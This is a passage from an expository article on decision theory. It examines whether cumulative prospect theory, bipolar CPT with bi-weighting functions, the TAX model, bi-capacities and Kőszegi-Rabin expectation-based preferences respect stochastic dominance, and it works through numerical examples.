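Wu and Markle's explanation is that people pay less attention to differences in probability when a prospect is mixed. Someone who ignored the probabilities would see that H has the larger gain ($4,200 against $3,000) and the smaller loss ($3,000 against $4,500), and would choose H. HKUST reports two suggestions about the cause. Losses may provoke an emotional reaction that affects how people treat the gains, or the brain may process gains and losses in different places, making them hard to compare.

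On this view, CPT can keep its form but needs different parameters for mixed prospects than for pure gains or pure losses. Changing the parameters this way can describe the choices, but it can also make CPT violate first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose the 1992 weighting function has γ = 0.61 for pure gains and γ = 0.5 for mixed prospects. The lower γ makes the function flatter in the middle and gives small chances more weight. Let the value of a gain equal its amount in money, and let losses count 2.25 times as much as gains.

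- A 10% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, scores 18.6.
- A 10% chance of $100, and otherwise a loss of one cent, scores about 19.7.

The second prospect is worse, but its one-cent loss makes it mixed, which raises the weight of the $100 prize from 0.186 to 0.198. Each set of parameters respects dominance on its own, and the violation comes from switching between them.

Birnbaum and Bahra favour another theory, the transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model. It treats a prospect as a list of branches, each with a probability and an outcome, and shifts weight between branches according to how their outcomes rank. With parameters from earlier studies, the model predicted most of the majority choices in their data fairly well, including when people would violate separability and when they would be indifferent.

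The computer code in *Test Birnbaum Bahra 2007*, which recalculates the model's scores, shows how much depends on the grouping of the marbles:

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Gain parts, split into three groups | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Gain parts, merged into two groups | 21.1 | 16.7 |
| Loss parts, split into three groups | −20.7 | −13.8 |
| Loss parts, merged into two groups | −16.7 | −21.1 |
| Mixed, split into four groups | −25.0 | −25.0 |
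| Mixed, merged into three groups | −15.5 | −34.5 |

When every group is merged, the model ranks F first in all three choices, as separability requires. When every group is split, it ranks both of G's parts above F's but ranks F and G equally. The full reversal appears only when the mixed prospects are merged and the parts are split, as they were in the experiment.

The model fits these data, but it can violate first-order stochastic dominance. It gives a 25% chance of $100 a score of 21.1 when the prize is listed once and 13.8 when it is split. Reducing the prize in the merged version to $99 only lowers its score to 20.9, so the model still ranks it above the split version with the $100 prize, which dominates it. The 1979 theory had a similar problem with split prizes.

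Greco and Rindone propose a third explanation, that people weigh the chances of gains and losses together. The hope of winning $4,200 may make a possible loss of $3,000 easier to accept, and a possible loss may make a gain less attractive. Their rule, bipolar CPT, uses a single set of parameters for all prospects. It also satisfies coalescing, so it can't explain choices that depend on how the marbles are grouped.

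### One weight for a gain and a loss

Bipolar CPT replaces the two weighting functions of CPT with one bi-weighting function ω(p, q). Here p is the probability of a gain, q is the probability of a loss of the same size in value, and the result is a number between −1 and 1. A prospect cannot yield a gain and a loss at once, so p + q is never more than 1. The possible pairs form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the weights are

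ω(0, 0) = 0, ω(1, 0) = 1 and ω(0, 1) = −1.

Greco and Rindone also require ω to increase with p and decrease with q. This condition is called bi-monotonicity, and the next section connects it to dominance.

The score of a random payoff X is

V(X) = ∫₀^∞ ω(Pr(u(X) ≥ t), Pr(u(X) ≤ −t)) dt.

Each t is the size of a gain or loss, measured in value. For each size, the rule takes the chance of a gain at least that large and the chance of a loss at least that large, and gives the pair one weight. The integral adds up these weights over all sizes.

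Prospect A from the first section wins $100 with probability 0.5, loses $50 with probability 0.3 and otherwise pays nothing. Under the 1992 value function, the win is worth 57.5 and the loss −70.4. For sizes up to 57.5, both the win and the loss are at least that large, so the weight is ω(0.5, 0.3). From 57.5 to 70.4, only the loss is, so the weight is ω(0, 0.3). Beyond 70.4, neither is, and the weight is ω(0, 0) = 0. A's score is therefore 57.5 × ω(0.5, 0.3) plus about 13 × ω(0, 0.3).

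The comparison is by value, not dollar amount. Because of loss aversion, a $50 loss counts here as larger than a $100 gain.

This also explains why bipolar CPT avoids the jump that separate parameters cause. A one-cent loss changes the weight only for sizes up to the value of one cent. Above that, the weight is the same as if the prospect had no losses, so a tiny loss can change the score only slightly.

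### When the rule agrees with CPT

If a prospect has no losses, q is zero at every size above zero, and the score becomes ∫₀^∞ ω(Pr(u(X) ≥ t), 0) dt, which is the CPT score with w+(p) = ω(p, 0). If a prospect has no gains, p is zero, and the score is the CPT score with w−(q) = −ω(0, q). Every bipolar rule therefore matches a CPT rule on prospects with only gains or only losses, so the large body of evidence from such prospects supports both kinds of rule equally well.

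The two rules also agree on mixed prospects if

ω(p, q) = w+(p) − w−(q).

The integral then splits into one integral for gains and one for losses, which is the CPT formula. No other ω matches CPT on every prospect. A prospect with probability p of a gain worth 1 and probability q of a loss worth −1 has a bipolar score of ω(p, q) and a CPT score of w+(p) − w−(q), so the scores match on all such prospects only if ω(p, q) = w+(p) − w−(q) for every p and q.

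CPT is thus a special case of bipolar CPT where the chance of a loss doesn't affect the weight of a gain. When ω doesn't have this form, the two scores can differ, but only because of sizes that both a possible gain and a possible loss reach. If a prospect combines a huge gain with a very small loss, joint weighting can change its score only slightly.

To apply the rule, Greco and Rindone adapt several familiar weighting functions. Their version of the 1992 function is

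ω(p, q) = (p^γ − q^δ) / {[p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ) + [q^δ + (1 − q)^δ]^(1/δ) − 1}.

When q = 0, the second bracket equals 1 and cancels the −1, which leaves the 1992 function for gains. When p = 0, the formula gives minus the 1992 function for losses. When both are positive, the numerator compares p and q and the denominator depends on both, so the formula does not split into a gain term and a loss term.

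### The reversal step by step

With the 1992 parameters (γ = 0.61, δ = 0.69, a value exponent of 0.88 and a loss aversion of 2.25), this function reproduces Wu and Markle's reversal. H's gain of $4,200 has a value of 1,543 and its loss of $3,000 has a value of −2,583. L's gain of $3,000 has a value of 1,148 and its loss of $4,500 has a value of −3,690.

| Prospect | Sizes in value | p | q | ω(p, q) | Contribution |
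|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 to 1,543 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 28 |
| H | 1,543 to 2,583 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.454 | −472 |
| L | 0 to 1,148 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 292 |
| L | 1,148 to 3,690 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.294 | −746 |

Each range contributes its width multiplied by its weight. H scores about −443 and L about −454, so the rule ranks H first.

It also ranks each part of L above the matching part of H. The gain parts score 649 for H and 652 for L, and the loss parts score −1,172 for H and −1,083 for L. These are ordinary CPT scores, because each part contains only gains or only losses. CPT adds the two scores for each option, which gives −523 for H and −431 for L, so it chooses L.

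Joint weighting thus raises H's score by 80 and lowers L's by 23. Both changes come entirely from the first range of each prospect. For H, CPT gives that range a weight of 0.421 − 0.454 = −0.033, so an even chance of a gain and a loss of the same size slightly lowers the prospect's score. Under joint weighting, the weight is 0.018, so the same chance slightly raises the score. For L, the weight falls from 0.275 under CPT to 0.255 under joint weighting.

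The result depends on the stakes. If L's loss were $6,000, its loss part would score −1,395, below H's −1,172, and the rule would fail to predict the 63% majority preference for L's loss part. CPT would then rank H above L too, so the example would no longer distinguish the two rules.

Even with the $4,500 loss, the scores match the direction of the majorities but not their size. The gain parts' scores differ by 3 points out of about 650, although 85% of participants chose L's gain part.

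### How well the rule fits the data

Greco and Rindone then looked for one set of parameters to fit all 34 of Wu and Markle's tests. They chose γ = 0.9, δ = 0.89, a loss aversion of 1.77, and exponents of 0.68 for gains and 0.79 for losses. By their count, the rule matches the majority's preference in all but three of the mixed choices, three of the choices between gain parts, and seven of the choices between loss parts. They also report that it fully explains the reversed preferences in six tests.

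The published parameters don't support the claim about the six tests. In the test above, with the $6,000 loss from their table, the formula gives H a score of about −346 and L about −303, so it ranks L first. With a $4,500 loss, L's lead is even larger. The formula also ranks L first in the other five tests:

| H | L | H's score | L's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%: +$750; 60%: −$1,000 | 60%: +$500; 40%: −$1,500 | −205 | −194 |
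| 30%: +$1,000; 70%: −$200 | 70%: +$400; 30%: −$500 | −42 | −38 |
| 50%: +$4,800; 50%: −$1,500 | 75%: +$3,000; 25%: −$3,000 | −126 | −108 |
| 50%: +$5,000; 50%: −$3,000 | 75%: +$3,000; 25%: −$6,000 | −328 | −303 |
| 50%: +$2,025; 50%: −$875 | 60%: +$1,800; 40%: −$1,000 | −98 | −76 |

This is expected because when γ and δ are both 1, the bi-weighting function becomes ω(p, q) = p − q, which has the separable form. With values of about 0.9, it is still nearly separable, so a prospect with two clearly better parts will almost always get the higher total. The printed parameters may be a misprint, or Greco and Rindone may have calculated some of the predictions with other values. Either way, their table doesn't show that one set of parameters can account for the reversals across these tests.

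For Birnbaum and Bahra's marbles, Greco and Rindone lower γ to 0.74 and keep the other parameters. Here the calculation works, and the scores match all three majorities:

| | F | G | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | −11.07 | −11.11 | 76% for F |
| Gain parts | 6.67 | 6.71 | 71% for G |
| Loss parts | −19.28 | −18.25 | 65% for G |

Two of the three differences are only 0.04. With γ = 0.9, the rule would also rank G above F in the mixed choice, with values of −11.3 for G and −12.9 for F. So the rule's success depends on choosing γ from a narrow range after seeing the data, and on assuming that the grouping of the marbles had no effect.

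Bipolar CPT can therefore produce the reversals that CPT rules out, but the evidence that it predicts them is limited. A better test would estimate ω from one set of a person's choices and use it to predict the rest.

### Two meanings of hedging

Greco and Rindone call the shift towards H in mixed choices "gain-loss hedging". Bastianello, Chateauneuf and Cornet use the same name for a different idea, in which a gain cancels a loss in the same state of the world. They use this idea to characterise CPT itself.

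For example, adding a sure gain of $100 to an even chance of losing $100 gives an even chance of winning $100. If value equals money and losses get no extra weight, the 1992 weighting functions give scores of −45.4 for the chance of loss, 100 for the sure gain and 42.1 for the combination. The first two scores add up to 54.6, which is more than the combination's score. Under Quiggin's rule, the sum would equal the combination's score, because w−(0.5) = 1 − w+(0.5).

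This is consistent with separability. The gain part and the loss part of a single prospect pay out in different states, so they never cancel, and CPT adds their scores to get the prospect's score. Hedging in Greco and Rindone's sense occurs when the prospect's score differs from that sum.

Their mathematical result shows how much addition survives. It concerns choices where the probabilities may be unknown, so the rule attaches weights directly to pairs of events: one event that brings a gain and another that brings a loss. Outcomes are measured in value. Greco and Rindone prove that a rule must have the bipolar form if it meets three conditions:

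- It scores a sure gain of 1 at 1 and a sure loss of 1 at −1.
- It never gives a lower score to a prospect that is at least as good in every state.
- It adds the scores of two prospects whenever they never have opposite signs in any state and the sizes of their outcomes rank the states in the same order.

Suppose X pays +10 in one state and −5 in another, and Y pays +20 and −1 in the same states. Their signs match and both have their larger outcome in the first state, so the score of X + Y must equal the sum of their scores. But X's gain part pays +10 and 0, while its loss part pays 0 and −5. The larger outcomes of these parts fall in different states, so the third condition doesn't require their scores to add up to the score of X.

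## The monotonicity condition for joint weighting

In bipolar CPT, the joint weight ω(p, q) is bi-monotone if it rises with the chance p of a gain and falls with the chance q of an equally large loss. Greco and Rindone prove that bipolar CPT always respects dominance when ω is bi-monotone, and they show how to build a violation when it is not.

In CPT, ω(p, q) = w+(p) − w−(q). This function rises in p exactly when w+ is increasing and falls in q exactly when w− is increasing, so the earlier condition for CPT is a special case of this one.

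Greco and Rindone make bi-monotonicity part of the definition of a bi-weighting function, so their theorem needs no further assumption. But anyone who writes down a formula for ω, or fits one to data, still has to check that it satisfies bi-monotonicity.

### Why bi-monotonicity is enough

Suppose that P dominates Q and that the same value function u scores both. Pick any size t above zero, measured in value. Dominance implies two things about this size:

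- P is at least as likely as Q to bring a gain worth t or more.
- P is no more likely than Q to bring a loss worth t or more.

Let p and q be P's chances of such a gain and such a loss, and let p′ and q′ be Q's. Then p ≥ p′ and q ≤ q′. If we start with Q's pair, lowering the chance of a loss from q′ to q cannot reduce ω, and neither can then raising the chance of a gain from p′ to p. So P's weight at size t is at least as high as Q's.

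The order of these steps matters, which Greco and Rindone don't mention. Suppose Q's pair is (0.4, 0.6) and P's is (0.6, 0.4). Raising the chance of a gain first would give (0.6, 0.6), which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 1.2. Lowering the chance of a loss first gives (0.4, 0.4), where ω is defined. This order always works, since p′ + q ≤ p′ + q′ ≤ 1.

The score is the integral of the weights over all sizes. P's weight is at least as high as Q's at every size, so P's score is at least as high as Q's. (The printed proof ends with V(P) ≤ V(Q). This is a misprint, because the line before it implies the opposite.)

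Prospects A and B from the first section illustrate the proof. A wins $100 with probability 0.5 and loses $50 with probability 0.3, while B wins or loses the same amounts with probability 0.4 each. The weights below come from Greco and Rindone's version of the 1992 function, with γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69, and the sizes come from the 1992 value function.

| Sizes in value | A's chances (gain, loss) | A's weight | B's chances (gain, loss) | B's weight |
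|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 57.5 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.116 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.021 |
| 57.5 to 70.4 | (0, 0.3) | −0.328 | (0, 0.4) | −0.392 |

A has the higher weight in both ranges, so it must have the higher score. The totals are about 2.5 for A and −3.8 for B.

As with CPT, u only has to be increasing, and ω doesn't have to be continuous. Loss aversion affects only which pairs (p, q) arise, and the inequality holds for every pair.

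### Building a violation when the condition fails

Suppose ω is not bi-monotone. Then there are two pairs with p ≥ p′ and q ≤ q′ for which ω(p, q) is nevertheless lower than ω(p′, q′). Greco and Rindone take a gain x and a loss y of the same size v, so that u(x) = v and u(y) = −v, and compare two prospects:

- R pays x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise nothing.
- S pays x with probability p′, y with probability q′, and otherwise nothing.

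R dominates S because it offers at least as good a chance of the gain and at most as large a chance of the loss, and the pairs (p, q) and (p′, q′) differ. At every size up to v, R's weight is ω(p, q) and S's is ω(p′, q′). At larger sizes, both weights are zero. The scores are therefore v × ω(p, q) for R and v × ω(p′, q′) for S, and the rule ranks S, the dominated prospect, higher.

This argument needs both pairs to lie in the triangle where p + q is at most 1. Greco and Rindone take them from the whole square, in which p and q each run from 0 to 1, but only pairs in the triangle correspond to prospects. Violations of monotonicity outside the triangle are therefore harmless. For example, ω(p, q) = p − q − 3p²q² is bi-monotone on the triangle but not on the whole square, since raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 with q at 0.9 lowers it from −1.66 to −1.97. A programmer who tested the function on the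 whole square would reject it unnecessarily.

The reference point must also stay fixed. If it moved with the prospect, the same $100 could count as a different gain in R than in S, and the comparison would no longer depend on ω alone.

Finally, the chooser must be able to face a gain and a loss of equal size in value. With a continuous value function and payoffs in money, such a pair always exists. Under the 1992 value function, a $100 gain matches a loss of about $40. But if an agent faces only a short list of outcomes, a faulty ω can still satisfy dominance. For illustration, suppose ω(p, q) = p − q + 2pq and value equals money. Someone has a 60% chance of winning $100. If their chance of losing $100 rises from 10% to 30%, the score rises from 62 to 66, which violates dominance. If the possible loss is $200 instead, the same change lowers the score from 52 to 36. Sizes up to $100 still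 add 4 points, but sizes between $100 and $200 involve only the loss and subtract 20.

### Strict respect and ties

As stated, the theorem shows only that the rule weakly respects dominance. If ω is strictly increasing in p and strictly decreasing in q, the rule strictly respects dominance for prospects with finitely many outcomes.

The reasoning is the same as for CPT. If P dominates Q, then over some range of sizes P has either a strictly higher chance of a gain at least that large or a strictly lower chance of a loss at least that large. P's weight is strictly higher than Q's over that range and at least as high everywhere else, so its score is strictly higher.

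With infinitely many outcomes, the same conclusion holds if both scores are finite. Infinite scores can tie under joint weighting, as they can under CPT, because the two rules agree on prospects with only gains.

If ω is flat somewhere, a prospect can tie with one it dominates. Suppose ω(p, q) is zero whenever p and q differ by at most 0.1, and p − q otherwise. This function never decreases as p rises or increases as q rises, so the rule respects dominance weakly. But it gives a score of zero both to a prospect with a 45% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100, and to one with a 40% chance of each, even though the first dominates the second.

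### A failure that shows only in mixed prospects

The invented function p − q + 2pq belongs to a family that shows what joint weighting adds to the problem:

ω(p, q) = p − q − c × p × q.

The number c measures how strongly gains and losses interact. When c is zero, the function reduces to p − q and the rule averages the values. When c is positive, a gain and a loss count for less together than apart, and when c is negative, they count for more.

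If a prospect has only gains, q is zero and the weight is p. If it has only losses, p is zero and the weight is −q. So for every value of c, the rule scores these prospects by their average value, and we cannot infer c from tests that use only such prospects.

The function is bi-monotone exactly when c lies between −1 and 1, inclusive. Each unit of extra gain probability changes ω by 1 − cq. When there is still room to add gain probability, q can be any probability below 1, so this change is always positive exactly when c is at most 1. Each unit of extra loss probability changes ω by −(1 + cp), which by the same reasoning is always negative exactly when c is at least −1.

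Here is what happens at c = 2, with value equal to money:

| Chance of winning $100 | Chance of losing $100 | Score of gain part | Score of loss part | Score of whole prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 30 | −60 | −66 |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | −60 | −62 |

The first prospect dominates the second but scores lower. When the chance of losing is 60%, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning adds 1 to the score directly but subtracts 1.2 through the interaction, so the extra 20 percentage points lower the score by 4.

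This fault would be hard to spot without looking at mixed prospects, because the rule ranks the two gain parts correctly and the two loss parts equally, and ω stays within the permitted range from −1 to 1. CPT can't fail in this way. If one of its weighting functions decreases somewhere, the problem also appears in some pair of prospects with only gains or only losses.

One simple check would catch the fault. A bi-monotone ω satisfies

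ω(0, q) ≤ ω(p, q) ≤ ω(p, 0),

so a mixed prospect can never score below its loss part or above its gain part. This is what dominance requires, since replacing every loss with zero improves a prospect and replacing every gain with zero makes it worse. The first prospect in the table fails the check, because −66 is below −60. Passing it doesn't prove that ω is bi-monotone, though, because the weight could still dip between the two limits.

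The monotonicity condition also limits the psychological effects that Greco and Rindone use to motivate the rule. The hope of a gain may make a 60% chance of losing $100 easier to accept, but the risk of a loss must never make the gain so unappealing that the person would prefer no chance of winning.

### Safe parameters for the published functions

Greco and Rindone propose joint versions of three familiar weighting functions and prove a safe range for each.

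| Function | Proven safe range |
|---|---|
| Kahneman-Tversky (the 1992 function) | γ and δ between 1/2 and 1 |
| Lattimore-Baker-Witte | α above 1/2; γ and δ above 0 and at most 1 |
| Prelec | α between 0 and 1; γ and δ above 0 |

In these ranges, ω strictly rises in p and strictly falls in q, so the rule respects dominance strictly for prospects with finitely many outcomes. The ranges are sufficient, but Greco and Rindone do not show that any of them is necessary. The three functions behave differently outside them.

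**The Prelec version** is the easiest to analyse. It takes the difference p^γ − q^δ, applies Prelec's function to the absolute size of that difference, and restores the sign:

ω(p, q) = ± exp(−(−ln |p^γ − q^δ|)^α).

The difference rises in p and falls in q. The remaining steps turn a larger difference into a larger weight, so ω also rises in p and falls in q. This holds for every positive α, including values above 1, which are excluded only to give the function its usual shape. Any number of safe functions can be built the same way, by subtracting an increasing function of q from an increasing function of p and then applying any increasing function that gives the right values at the corners of the triangle.

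The Kahneman-Tversky version divides p^γ − q^δ by a quantity that also depends on p and q, so a larger difference doesn't guarantee a larger weight. Greco and Rindone show that the denominator is never below 1, so ω has the same sign as the numerator. They then bound the slope of ω separately for positive and negative ω.

Their range cannot extend down to zero. When q is zero, ω is the ordinary 1992 function, which is not always increasing when its parameter is below Rieger and Wang's limit of about 0.28. *Optimal Investment with Transaction Costs under Cumulative Prospect Theory in Discrete Time*, a 2015 paper on portfolio choice, also gives 0.28 as the relaxed lower limit for the ordinary functions.

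Greco and Rindone's own bounds show that joint weighting needs no stricter limit. Suppose ω is positive. The bounds imply that when p is below 1/2, ω rises with p at least as fast, in percentage terms, as w+ does. When p is 1/2 or more, ω rises with p in any case. So if w+ is increasing, ω rises with p wherever ω is positive. The same argument with gains and losses swapped shows that ω falls with q wherever ω is negative, if w− is increasing.

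The other main case is a rising q where ω is positive. The only difficulty arises when q is above 1/2, and there it is enough that

[q / (1 − q)]^(1−δ) ≤ 1 + δ / (p^γ − q^δ).

If γ and δ are both from 0.28 to 1, the left side is below 2 and the right side is above 2.7. The same swap covers the case where p rises and ω is negative. The joint function is therefore bi-monotone for γ and δ down to about 0.28, although between 0.28 and 1/2 this relies on the numerical evidence that the ordinary functions are increasing.

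For this family, it is enough to check gains alone and losses alone. All the parameter values that Greco and Rindone use to fit experimental choices are within their proven range. Bipolar CPT can therefore produce the reversals from the previous section without ever ranking a dominated prospect above the one that dominates it. Neither the TAX model nor a switch between two sets of CPT parameters is guaranteed to avoid such rankings.

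**The Lattimore-Baker-Witte version** needs more care. The ordinary function is

w(p) = αp^γ / [αp^γ + (1 − p)^γ],

where α raises or lowers the whole curve and γ controls how much it bends. It is increasing for every positive α and γ. The joint version is

ω(p, q) = α(p^γ − q^δ) / [αp^γ + (1 − p)^γ + αq^δ + (1 − q)^δ − 1],

and it can fail even though the ordinary function never does. Take α = 0.25 and γ = δ = 1, with value equal to money. An 80% chance of losing $100, and otherwise nothing, scores −50. If the remaining 20% pays $100 instead of nothing, the prospect is clearly better, but its score falls to −60.

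When γ and δ are both 1, the slope of ω in p has the same sign as 1 − 2(1 − α)q. This slope is positive for every q below 1 only if α is at least 1/2, so Greco and Rindone's limit is exact in this case. More strongly curved functions allow a somewhat lower α. For example, when γ and δ are both 1/2, monotonicity still holds at α = 0.4.

Greco and Rindone list six published pairs of estimates for the ordinary function, with α between 0.65 and 0.84 and γ between 0.44 and 0.79. All six pairs satisfy the condition. However, the joint formula has a single α for gains and losses, so it can't use both of Mohammed Abdellaoui's estimates in the list, 0.65 for gains and 0.84 for losses.

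### Events without given probabilities

When the probabilities are unknown, Greco and Rindone's rule attaches its weights directly to events, which are sets of possible states of the world.

The usual tool for this is a capacity, which gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain event. An event never gets less weight than another event it contains. Unlike with probabilities, the weight of two mutually exclusive events combined need not equal the sum of their individual weights.

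A bi-capacity does the same for pairs of events. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part I*, define it as a function μ(A, B), where A and B have no state in common. Think of A as the event that brings a gain of 1 and B as the event that brings a loss of 1, with nothing in every other state. The function must meet these conditions:

- μ is 0 when both events are empty, 1 when A contains every state, and −1 when B contains every state.
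- μ never falls when A gets larger or B gets smaller.

Each state can belong to A, to B or to neither, so n states produce 3ⁿ pairs. Three states produce 27 pairs and ten produce 59,049. The first condition fixes the weights of only three pairs. A bi-weighting function is much simpler, because the weight depends only on two probabilities.

The bipolar Choquet integral turns these weights into a score. With payoffs f measured in value, it is

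V(f) = ∫₀^∞ μ(states where f > t, states where f < −t) dt.

This is the bipolar CPT formula with events in place of their probabilities. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part II*, give an example with payoffs of −1, 3 and 2 in states 1, 2 and 3:

- For sizes from 0 to 1, states 2 and 3 bring a gain and state 1 brings a loss, so the weight is μ({2, 3}, {1}).
- For sizes from 1 to 2, only the gains in states 2 and 3 are large enough, so the weight is μ({2, 3}, ∅), where ∅ is the empty event.
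- For sizes from 2 to 3, only state 2 counts, and the weight is μ({2}, ∅).

Each range has a width of 1, so the score is the sum of the three weights. If the payoff in state 1 improves from −1 to zero, the first weight becomes μ({2, 3}, ∅). This is at least as high as before, because the losing event has become smaller.

In general, if f is at least as good as g in every state, then at every size f's gain event contains g's, and g's loss event contains f's. The weight for f is therefore at least as high as the weight for g at every size, so f's score is at least as high as g's. Greco and Rindone give this proof in a working paper. Grabisch and Labreuche instead assume this property of the score as one of five axioms from which the integral can be derived.

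This result concerns statewise comparisons, a weaker guarantee than first-order dominance. The word "dominates" can be misleading in this literature. *Bipolar Fuzzy Integrals* (Greco and Rindone, 2012) uses it to mean that one alternative is at least as good as another on every criterion, without involving probabilities.

Many applications need only the weaker guarantee. Grabisch and Labreuche had in mind options that people judge on several criteria, some of which count for an option and some against. *Bi-capacity Choquet Integral for Sensor Fusion with Label Uncertainty* (2024) uses bi-capacities to combine readings from several sources. The "states" here are criteria or sensors. They have no probabilities, so first-order dominance has no meaning for them. The corresponding standard for ordinary capacities is Pareto dominance, which compares two options component by component. *RIGA* (2023)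 notes that the ordinary Choquet integral is compatible with Pareto dominance when the capacity never falls as events grow.

When the states have probabilities, a rule can respect statewise dominance and still violate first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a capacity gives the first a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.6. The capacity meets its conditions, since neither state contains the other. If value equals money, a prospect that pays $110 in the first state and nothing otherwise scores 33, while one that pays $100 in the second state and nothing otherwise scores 60. The $110 prospect first-order stochastically dominates because it offers the same chance of a larger prize, but the rule ranks the $100 prospect higher. The statewise guarantee doesn't apply because neither prospect is at least as good as the other in every state.

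A bi-capacity guarantees the premise about statewise comparisons in the philosophical argument for dominance, but not the other premise, Stochasticism. Stochasticism fails in this example because a prospect that pays $100 in the first state scores 30 and one that pays $100 in the second scores 60, although both offer an even chance of $100.

### Tying the weights to probabilities

To rule out such cases, the weights have to depend on events only through their probabilities. Suppose a bi-capacity gives different weights to two pairs of events with the same probabilities. Take the pair with the lower weight and improve its payoffs very slightly. The improved prospect dominates the other one, but for a small enough improvement its score is still lower. So respecting dominance requires a function ω with

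μ(A, B) = ω(Pr(A), Pr(B)),

which is the form that bipolar CPT uses.

Economists already knew the corresponding result for ordinary capacities. Wakker (1990), in *Under stochastic dominance Choquet-expected utility and anticipated utility are identical*, argues that the Choquet rule for unknown probabilities becomes Quiggin's rank-dependent rule when probabilities are known. Wakker (1996) restates the result as follows: stochastic dominance implies that the capacity is a non-decreasing function of probability.

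The requirement that the weight be non-decreasing in probability does not follow from the other conditions. Suppose one state has a probability of 0.4 and a weight of 0.7, while the other has a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 0.3. The weight is a function of probability, since no two events have the same probability, and the capacity still meets its conditions. But a 40% chance of $100 scores 70, while a 60% chance of $100 scores 30. The capacity conditions allow this because they compare an event only with events that contain it, and neither state contains the other. This cannot happen when the states are equally likely, because a less likely event then has the same probability as some part of a more likely one. In general, ω has to be bi-monotone at the probabilities that can occur.

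In their working paper, Greco and Rindone look for conditions under which a person's choices reveal a consistent view of how plausible each event is when no probabilities are given. The simplest condition is that, for any two events A and B, if someone would rather win on A than on B while some other event brings a loss, then they would also rather lose on B than on A while any other event brings a gain, and vice versa. Someone who thinks A is more plausible than B should choose this way.

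Greco and Rindone prove that this condition yields a capacity ν and a function ω with

μ(A, B) = ω(ν(A), ν(B)),

where ω increases in its first argument and decreases in its second. The capacity represents how plausible the person finds each event, and ω represents how they trade off gains against losses.

This consistency doesn't guarantee first-order dominance. A person with weights of 0.3 and 0.6 for two states can meet the condition by preferring to win on the second state and to lose on the first. If the states' probabilities aren't given, the person may find the second state more plausible, and taking $100 there over $110 on the first isn't a mistake. But the same choice violates dominance if the states are known to be equally likely. When the probabilities are known, the theorem for bipolar CPT applies only if ν is a non-decreasing function of them.

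## Rules that compare outcomes with each other or penalise spread

Bi-monotonicity guarantees that a rule respects dominance only when the rule scores every prospect from the same reference point. In many rules, the prospect itself helps determine what counts as a gain or a loss. For example, someone who expects a prize feels its absence as a loss, and an investor who dislikes volatility measures each return against the average return. Improving one outcome can then make the other outcomes count as worse. Some of these rules violate dominance much more easily than others.

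As before, value equals money in the examples unless they mention a utility function.

### Expectations as the reference point

In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) propose that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get. If they expected a gamble, they compare the outcome with each amount the gamble could have paid, weighting each comparison by that amount's probability. For example, someone who expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50 feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100.

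The utility of receiving x after expecting r is x plus a gain-loss term. This term is η(x − r) if x is above r, and ηλ(x − r) if x is below r. The number η measures how much gains and losses matter compared with the money itself, and λ measures how much more a loss counts than an equal gain.

People who choose shortly before the outcome have already formed their expectations, but those who choose long in advance, as with most insurance, come to expect whatever they chose. Kőszegi and Rabin call the rule for choices made long in advance choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. It compares each prospect with itself and selects the one with the highest score.

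Suppose η = 1 and λ = 2.25, and someone can have a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100.

| | Receives nothing | Receives the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Expected nothing | 0 | 20 |
| Expected the ticket | −22.5 | −1.25 |

The ticket scores higher in each row. When expectations are fixed, a dominating prospect always scores higher, because the score is an expected utility with a strictly increasing utility function. But under the choice-acclimating rule, an agent that turns down the ticket expects nothing, and one that accepts it expects a chance of $100. The agent therefore compares the 0 in the first row with the −1.25 in the second and turns down the ticket, although the ticket dominates getting nothing.

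A person who can still take the ticket at the last moment will do so, because taking it scores higher whatever they expected. Knowing this, they can't really expect to get nothing, and they end up with a score of −1.25. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that having such options can make people worse off.

### The weighting function behind the rule

To see when this happens, let X be the outcome of a prospect and let X′ be a second, independent draw from the same prospect, which represents the expectation. The score is

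V = E[X] + η × (average amount by which X exceeds X′) − ηλ × (average amount by which X falls short of X′).

Since X and X′ have the same distribution, the two average amounts are equal, and each is half the expected absolute difference between the draws. Therefore

V = E[X] − Λ × ½E|X − X′|, where Λ = η(λ − 1).

For the ticket, the two draws differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and when they do, the difference is $100. Half the expected difference is $9, so the score is 10 − 1.25 × 9 = −1.25.

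The same formula can be written with a probability weighting function. Take any payoff level and let p be the chance that the prospect exceeds it. The two draws land on opposite sides of that level with probability 2p(1 − p). Adding this up over all levels gives the expected absolute difference, just as adding up p over all levels above the worst outcome gives the average payoff above that outcome. So the rule gives each level the weight

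w(p) = p − Λp(1 − p).

This makes it a case of Quiggin's rank-dependent rule, which respects dominance strictly when w is strictly increasing. The slope of w is 1 − Λ + 2Λp. When Λ is positive, the slope is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − Λ, so w increases everywhere only if Λ is at most 1. At Λ = 1, w(p) = p², which is still strictly increasing on [0, 1].

At Λ = 1.25, w falls until p reaches 10% and returns to zero at 20%, so a less than 20% chance of a prize scores worse than nothing. The rule can even rank a prospect below a sure amount smaller than the prospect's worst outcome. For example, a sure $101 with a 10% chance of $100 more scores 99.75, less than a sure $100.

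There is a simple way to understand the threshold. The smaller of two draws equals their average minus half their difference, so the score can also be written as

V = (1 − Λ) × E[X] + Λ × E[smaller of X and X′].

A dominating prospect has a higher average payoff and a higher expected value for the smaller of two draws. The score is a weighted average of these two quantities if Λ is between 0 and 1, but the average payoff gets a negative weight if Λ is above 1.

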